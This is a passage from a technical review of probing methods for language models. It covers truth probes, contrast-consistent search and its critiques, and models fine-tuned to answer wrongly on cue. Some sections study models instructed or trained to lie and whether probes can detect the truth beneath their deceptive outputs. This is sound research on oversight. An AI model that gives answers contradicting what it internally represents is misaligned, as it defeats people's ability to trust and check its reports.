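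Canby and colleagues attribute the low scores to erasure itself. Changing the number of "boy" gives "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number, so an erased activation corresponds to no possible input. The scores may also be a little unfair to erasure, because the validation probes were trained on intact activations. If a probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 for every erased activation, the erasure counts as incomplete even though no information about number is left. In defence of the measure, the model's later layers were also trained on intact activations, and what matters here is how they process the edited ones.

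No method did well everywhere. Nonlinear switches, which follow a probe's gradient as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was best in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model, and reports that its own switching method beat AlterRep and two gradient methods in most tests.

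Switching therefore looks like the better test for a property with two values, such as number. It is less obvious what to switch a part of speech or a phrase boundary to, and Canby and colleagues did not include LEACE in their comparison.

### What a probe reads and what drives the output

Erasing a whole property treats the probe's direction as one thing. Two papers from 2026 break it into parts. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for whether a statement is true and applied it to Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation h as a sum of features, each with a strength f and a direction d. The probe's score is then approximately

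w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

The size of w·d measures how strongly the probe weights a feature. To find the features that affect the model's answer, the team measured how much a small change in each f would alter the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both measures, though chance would give fewer than one.

They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 of the features from both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so it had not broken down.

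The contrast is partly due to how the features were selected, because the shared features were on the list of those that affect the output. It also shrank, to 12% against 8.5%, when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In addition, w·d does not measure whether a feature is ever active, and a feature with a large weight but a strength of zero adds nothing to the probe's score. When the team took strength into account, the 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the largest weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reading a probe's weights as a list of causes than against the probe itself.

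Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace a probe's score back through the network, whereas researchers normally trace the score of the next token. They call this concept-targeted attribution. They replace the feed-forward networks with approximations made of sparse features, so they can follow each feature's contribution along linear paths. In their example, a neutral report quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform …". The model may predict "removed", and a trace from that word might not show how the model recognised the message as toxic.

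In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the trace from a toxicity probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the trace from the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The effects were less cleanly separated for a truth probe. Removing the features specific to that probe lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the features that appeared in both traces lowered the score to 2.9 and changed two thirds of the tokens. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features specific to the truth probe had almost no effect, even on the probe's score.

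Palit and colleagues looked only at the next token, which is a narrow test of whether the model uses a signal. A toxicity signal that doesn't change the prediction of "removed" could still affect what the model writes a sentence later.

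## True and false statements: supervised truth probes

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Language models often state falsehoods in confident prose, and a working truth probe could be used to flag them. Truth is harder to probe for than the state of an Othello board because true sentences tend to differ from false ones in other ways, such as how often their words occur together. A probe may pick up one of those differences instead.

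### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from a guess that registering whether a sentence is true should help a model predict what comes next during training. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to other planets.

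In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over much longer training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction loss.

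Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentence templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the number with one from another row makes it false. They recorded the activation at the end of each statement in two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a classifier with three hidden layers on these activations. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not succeed by learning facts about, say, cities.

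Half the statements were true. The classifier's average accuracy at the best of five layers was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. The same classifier reached only 54% on BERT's vectors for the same sentences. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54%.

The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT generated. At layer 28 it got 64% right with the usual cutoff of 0.5, although its AUROC was 0.76. It classified too many plausible sentences as true. Raising the cutoff to about 0.88, a value chosen using a separate part of the data, increased accuracy to 71%.

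### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30B and got similar results. Then they tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies, in per cent, at the fourth layer from the end:

| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated, after extra training |
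|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

The extra training helped surprisingly little, given that it included the un-negated form of every test sentence and labelled negations from the other topic.

A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated fact the same answer as the original and get about 18% right. The probe on scientific facts got 37% right, still well below 50%, so it was evidently doing something between judging truth and ignoring the negation. It may have learned whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not". *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements, where the true sentences are also the ones whose words belong together.

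More negations in the training data would probably fix this particular failure, as Levinstein and Herrmann concede. Their broader objection is harder to answer. Supervised training requires statements that people can label with confidence, and the true ones among these are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online", rather than "true", would therefore also score well. Some labels are also doubtful, such as the dataset's labeling as true the claim that humans have five senses.

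### Truth in two dimensions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements in more varied forms. Their main datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers between 51 and 99. They added negated versions, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". In the false city statements, they used each country as often as it appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

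In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark looked for where LLaMA-2 models might store the truth of a statement. They ran a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacements at the end of the statement, including its full stop, pushed the answer towards "TRUE", so they used the activation at the full stop in layer 15 for most of their analysis of the 13-billion-parameter model.

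Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, separated true from false statements within each simple dataset, but not always in the same direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were opposite in early layers of the 13B model, at right angles in middle layers, and aligned in later ones. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model.

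Marks and Tegmark explain this pattern with two features, one for truth and one for something like close association. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for each, and association has twice the strength of truth. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would use the direction (1, 2):

| Statement | Truth | Association | Score on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 5 |
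| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. If the two features were equally strong, the direction separating true from false affirmative statements would be at right angles to the direction for negated ones. As the truth feature became stronger than the other, the two directions would move closer together, as they did in the later layers.

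The example also suggests training on all four statements, since the average true activation is then (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so association cancels out. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, adding negated cities to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated Spanish translations. Even probes trained only on number comparisons, in both forms, classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models. It is hard to think of a shallow feature of number words that would explain this.

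In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing truth probes rest on three flawed assumptions. They propose a probe with more than two classes rather than a change to the training statements.

### Two formulas for a direction

Most linear truth probes use logistic regression. It chooses the weights w and bias b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

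and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Marks and Tegmark compared this with a difference-in-means probe, which they call a mass-mean probe. It needs no optimisation:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, p = sigmoid(θ·h)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of true and false statements, and h is the activation after subtracting the overall average. For test data of the same kind as the training data, they add a correction:

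p = sigmoid(θᵀΣ⁻¹h)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class averages. It shows which coordinates vary together for reasons other than truth, and its inverse discounts that variation. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the corrected probe has the same direction as logistic regression.

A direction that classifies statements better can be worse for editing activations. Suppose truth moves an activation by 1 to the right and falsehood by 1 to the left, while an unrelated feature, such as formality, adds or subtracts (2, 2). The true statements are at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), and adding it moves each false statement to the true one with the same formality. But classifying along this direction with a cutoff of 0 gets only half the statements right, because formality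 also affects the first coordinate. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), along which formality cancels, and classifies all four correctly.

We can try to make the formal false statement at (1, 2) true by adding the difference of means, which gives (3, 2), the position of the formal true statement. Adding (1, −1) instead changes the logistic probe's score by the same amount, from the false average to the true one, but gives (2, 1). The first coordinate has moved only half as far, and the statement has become less formal. The second weight cancels formality in the probe's score, but changes formality when used in an edit. This illustrates Yao and colleagues' distinction between the best vector for reading a feature and the best one for changing it.

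### Making a false statement count as true

Marks and Tegmark tested the directions on prompts that ended with a Spanish translation and the words "This statement is:". For a false statement, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled to turn the average false statement into the average true one by that probe's own measure. For a true statement, they subtracted it. The effect for false statements is

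(D* − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and the star marks the edited runs. An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
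|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of truth probe were about equally accurate on these translations, but the difference-of-means probe had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, including those with probes trained on numbers. Its advantage was large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

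The last two rows cast doubt on the claim that these edits act on truth. Their probes were trained on text with no factual content that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. Such probes are poor at detecting truth in general, but editing with their difference-of-means direction still moved the 13B model 70% of the way from "false" to "true". The choice of test statements may explain this. Among the Spanish translations, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70B model assigns to a statement, so an edit that makes a statement look more probable could have much the same effect as one that makes it look true. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help to separate the effects of truth and probability.

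### Likelihood and wording

The evidence against the likelihood explanation is stronger for classification than for intervention. On datasets where true statements are usually less probable than false ones, probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance, so a probe that does well there must use something other than likelihood. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT assigns "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter and more familiar. Their classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

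A probe might also rely on the topic, date or wording of the text. The standard control is to train a second classifier on the same labels using only the text, for instance as word counts. The evidence that the activations contribute something is how much the probe outperforms this classifier, rather than how much it outperforms guessing. Surface wording gives a probe little information when every true statement is paired with a false one in the same template. A probe is more likely to rely on these cues when the label is whether the model will answer a question correctly, because some kinds of question are harder than others.

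### Dates and correct answers

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studies such a case. Researchers often test for confabulations, or confident wrong answers, by mixing easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model mostly gets the easy ones right and the recent ones wrong, so a probe meant to predict whether the model will answer correctly may only be detecting that a question mentions 2025.

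Kazei's benchmark has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known older questions correctly and 20% of those about events after the cutoff. If the benchmark had contained only these two groups, someone predicting whether the model answered correctly would have been right 71% of the time by always guessing "wrong", and 76% of the time by using only the date. Kazei therefore added obscure older questions, such as who won the 1968 Oscar for best actor. The model got a third of these right, so an early date no longer implied a correct answer.

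The probe takes the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. These are its accuracies, in per cent, next to the best of four baselines without access to the activations:

| What the probe predicts | Commonest label | Best baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
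| Correct answer, obscure questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Refusal rather than wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |

Removing one confound is not enough, as the second row shows. Among older questions, the date cannot explain the answers, and the probe beats guessing by 32 points. But the model got 77% of older history questions right and only 27% of older cinema questions. Kazei's counts imply that topic alone would predict the outcome 71% of the time. A baseline that also uses the question's other visible features comes within three points of the probe, and that gap is smaller than the variation between test folds.

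The baselines in the first two rows are rather generous because they include a person's judgment of how hard the question is. Without that judgment or the topic label, the best text baselines score 77.3% and 81.1%. The correctness probe's lead over a word-count baseline also grew from 6.0 to 9.8 points when a model with web search regraded the answers. The activations may therefore contain some information about correctness, but far less than the comparison with guessing suggests.

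The results for refusals are different. Qwen refused only questions about events after the cutoff, but when Kazei compared the probe with the text baseline on those questions alone, the probe still scored 9.6 points higher.

### Other models and stronger baselines

Correctness probes can detect more than the wording of the question. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, Kazei's probe beat the best text baseline by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Leaving out refusals reduced Llama's lead only to 20.8 points. When Kazei moved the probes between three question sets without retraining them, Llama's kept an average of 81% of their advantage over guessing, while Qwen's did slightly worse than guessing.

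The larger Qwen3-4B had a lead of only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that teaches it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

A more demanding version of the control uses questions whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026) applied this control to a different property, what a request requires of a model, such as looking something up. One of its 220 misleading questions is how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests checking an inventory, but the question already includes the answer, 44. Probes on four models beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points on this set. The baselines included classifiers that used sentence vectors from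 another neural network, which are harder to beat than those that used word counts.

No text baseline can settle the matter completely. A text classifier powerful enough to have learned the facts could also identify true statements, so beating a weak one shows only that the probe uses more than surface wording. *LUMOS* (2026) addresses part of the problem by applying Azaria and Mitchell's method to multiple-choice questions, scoring each of the four answers and choosing the highest. All four answers share the same question, so its topic and date cannot favour one of them by themselves, but an answer can still score higher because it sounds more plausible.

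Asking the model directly has also become a stronger baseline. Anthropic reports an average AUROC of 0.82 for models asked to classify their own statements as truthful, including lies they had been fine-tuned to tell, whereas OPT barely beat chance in 2023. A truth probe meant for practical use now has to outperform both the model's own answers and a text classifier. Neither Kazei nor Choo and colleagues probed a model with more than nine billion parameters, so their results don't test whether the clearer separation that Marks and Tegmark found at 70 billion continues in larger models.

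Kazei's interventions again show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model's output. Pushing Qwen's activations along the correctness direction had no consistent effect on whether it answered correctly. When they were pushed along the refusal direction by slightly less than the activation's own length, 97% of formerly wrong answers opened with phrases like "As of", but only 30% became refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, worked about as well. A second refusal probe, fitted to the same layer before its final rescaling, was almost as accurate as the original (88.9% against 89.4%), but its direction changed the opening word in only 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the original.

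## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth without labels

A supervised truth probe needs training statements that people can label, which is a problem if the goal is to learn what a model knows that people don't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to write answers that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. Labels from the same people would pass those errors on to a probe.

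Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses logic instead of labels. Exactly one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is right. They expected few features other than truth to have this structure, so they searched the activations for a direction that does.

### The method, step by step

The researcher writes each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

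The two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could use the second difference to give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. It would be perfectly consistent and would answer "yes" to everything. To prevent this, CCS subtracts each group's mean:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

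Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the "No" texts. Suppose one coordinate is 3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No", and another is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so subtracting each group's mean from its activations removes the first coordinate and leaves the truth coordinate unchanged. If "yes" were always right, the means would be (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and subtraction would remove the truth coordinate as well.

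A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p = sigmoid(w·h̃ + b). Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Giving every text a probability of 0 would minimise the confidence loss, but the consistency loss penalises that.

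| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", which gives ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)). For the first row, this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy for both possibilities and kept the higher one, which requires labels. They also described a way to decide which group is which without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. If the model can evaluate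 "and", the probe will put the joint statement on the false side.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, with six models that are now old and small. They mainly compared it with zero-shot answers, meaning whichever answer the model assigns a higher probability without seeing any examples. They calibrated these by shifting the cutoff until each answer came up half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

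| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | 67.2 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 |

The four-point advantage over calibrated answers differed between models. CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8% on T5, but did two points worse than the model's own answers on RoBERTa. Its accuracy varied about half as much from one prompt wording to another. The direction also transferred between tasks, with probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaging 71.8% on the other datasets.

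To test whether CCS could recover knowledge that a model's answers don't express, the team put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were little affected. But the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is only weak evidence that the model encodes the correct answer even when it gives a wrong one. Prefixes with correct answers had much the same effect, so the cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than the false answers. CCS also held up only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

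### Any yes-or-no property can reach the optimal loss

The case for CCS depends on the assumption that few features other than truth satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this loss perfectly.

Let c be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others. Take the probe with p⁺ = c and p⁻ = 1 − c. Then

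consistency loss = (c − (1 − (1 − c)))² = (c − c)² = 0

confidence loss = min(c, 1 − c)² = 0

The second line holds because either c or 1 − c is 0. The probe's answer is ½(c + (1 − (1 − c))) = c, so it reports the property and nothing else. Suppose the property is that the question mentions an animal:

| Question | Right answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
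| Are sharks mammals? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Japan? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The probe gets half the questions wrong with a loss of 0, and a perfect truth probe could do no better on the loss.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probabilities in between. Starting from any probe, we can pick any set of questions and replace p with 1 − p for both texts in each pair. A pair with (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry and corrected it. In their version, the confidence loss is also 0.01 both times, so the total loss is the same whichever set of answers we flip.

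The theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions. They don't show whether a linear probe can compute them from a particular model's activations, or which of the possible probes training will find. For example, a direction for "mentions an animal" would not be enough, because both texts in a pair mention the animal and would get the same score. The probe would need a direction along which animal questions with "Yes" and other questions with "No" both score high. CCS might therefore still find truth in practice, but the reason would have to be the model, the prompts or the training procedure, because the loss alone doesn't favor truth.

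### Banana, Shed and Alice

To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts. They compared CCS with two simpler unsupervised methods that use the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and the sign of the projection onto that direction gives the answer. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters, each centered on its own average.

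The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair contained the same review, labelled positive in one text and negative in the other. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well. The team then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in half the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the pairs by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly in many of 50 training runs with different random starting weights.

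This is a little surprising, since both texts in a pair end in the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" can depend on the word that follows. Suppose changing "negative" to "positive" raises some coordinate by 3 in the Banana pairs and by 1 in the Shed pairs. Subtracting the group means removes the average change of 2, leaving a difference of +1 in every Banana pair and −1 in every Shed pair. CCS looks for this kind of contrast.

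The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, with positive or negative chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, rather than represent the opinion itself. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more robust, and the team had to state Alice's view five times to get a similar effect.

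In the third experiment, Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text. According to the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. On those texts, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on the company texts. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the third experiment's result on three other models.

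Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still linearly decodable. The distractions changed only which feature stood out most.

### Why principal component analysis does almost as well

PCA does not use logic, yet its average accuracy in the original tests was 70.1%, close to CCS's 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

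Laurito and colleagues give a short derivation that makes this less puzzling. Let X = w·h̃⁺ and Y = w·h̃⁻ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction w. Both have an average of 0, because CCS has already subtracted the group means, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from 0, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA picks the direction with the largest variance, so it tends to pick one with a low CCS loss. Most of the success of CCS therefore probably comes from building contrast pairs and subtracting the means. Both methods then find whatever differs most between the two texts. In a clean dataset that may well be truth.

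### Normalising each cluster separately

The Banana example also suggests a fix, which is to subtract the means separately for Banana pairs and Shed pairs. This removes 3 from the first group and 1 from the second, leaving no distracting feature for the probe to pick up. But in practice nobody knows in advance what the distracting features are.

Laurito and colleagues therefore let a clustering algorithm find the groups. They average the two activations in each pair, ½(h⁺ + h⁻), and cluster these averages. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel out of the average, while anything the two texts share remains. They then subtract the means within each cluster and train the probe as usual. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews:

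| Distraction | Method | Usual means | Cluster means | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair works well for random words. For Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but hardly changes PCA, which was less affected to begin with. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion had a weaker effect across their models than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

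Clustering doesn't make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when a preface attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster means, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. Laurito and colleagues interpret the gap between prompts as a difference between the model's own knowledge and that of a character it simulates. But logistic regression scored 0.81 with either prompt, so a probe trained with labels could find the information equally well with both. The preface may just have made truth stand out more.

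Farquhar and colleagues think simulated characters are a problem for any method of this kind. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more logical requirements to the loss would exclude Banana and Shed, but not a character's beliefs if they are consistent. Burns argued in 2022 that there would be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

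### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

The disagreement is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows when their answers contradict the information they encode. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for which this is known. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

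Their most demanding test trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model answers the hard questions wrongly. A probe that has learned to predict the model's output will fail, while one that has learned to track the truth should succeed. The score works like Garg's measure for Othello: it is the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that the probe's AUROC recovers. The floor is 0.53, the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. These are the average results:

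| Probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single texts | 0.68 |
| Difference of means on single texts | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.72 |
| CCS | 0.54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.54 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.15 |
| PCA, trained on all questions | 0.36 |

All the probes recovered part of the gap, so the models still represented the right answers while giving Bob's wrong ones. But the supervised probes did better, even though their labels covered only easy questions. (CCS and PCA also needed some labels, to settle the sign.)

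The last two rows are the most damaging for unsupervised methods. These methods have the advantage that they need no labels, so they can also be trained on the hard, untrustworthy cases, but doing so made both methods much worse. A plausible reason is that mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts introduces another strong contrast, as Banana and Shed did. Varied wording also hurt CCS. When Mallen and colleagues used many prompt templates instead of one for Mistral 7B, the gap recovered by CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct brought CCS back to 0.52.

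CCS and PCA had one advantage in later layers, where they rarely followed the model's output instead of the truth when Bob's name appeared. Supervised probes sometimes did, so researchers had to choose the layer carefully. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a supervised method that was also less prone to this would be worth having.

### Harder tests in 2026

Most of the datasets used to evaluate CCS suited it because truth was the most prominent contrast, both answers were equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time, using the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

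They tested CCS and PCA alongside several alternatives. One was an easy-to-hard probe, trained with labels on simple number comparisons from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and then applied to the harder task. Another was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labeled some examples and was then given them with its own labels in the next round. They also tried a probe trained on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, and ensembles that combined 128 or 256 random directions or principal components.

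**Salient distractors.** The model had to judge which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion, although it had helped CCS when the prompt included Alice's.

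The methods failed more clearly on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe failed too, so labels on an unrelated task don't guarantee that a probe will pick out truth. Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures only because they had the correct labels, which someone using these methods on questions that people can't check wouldn't have.

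**Unbalanced data.** If nearly all training examples have the same label, subtracting the means should also remove the information about truth, as in the toy example above. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on single solutions to mathematics problems. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data. When all were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data. This surprised the team, and the toy example can't explain it.

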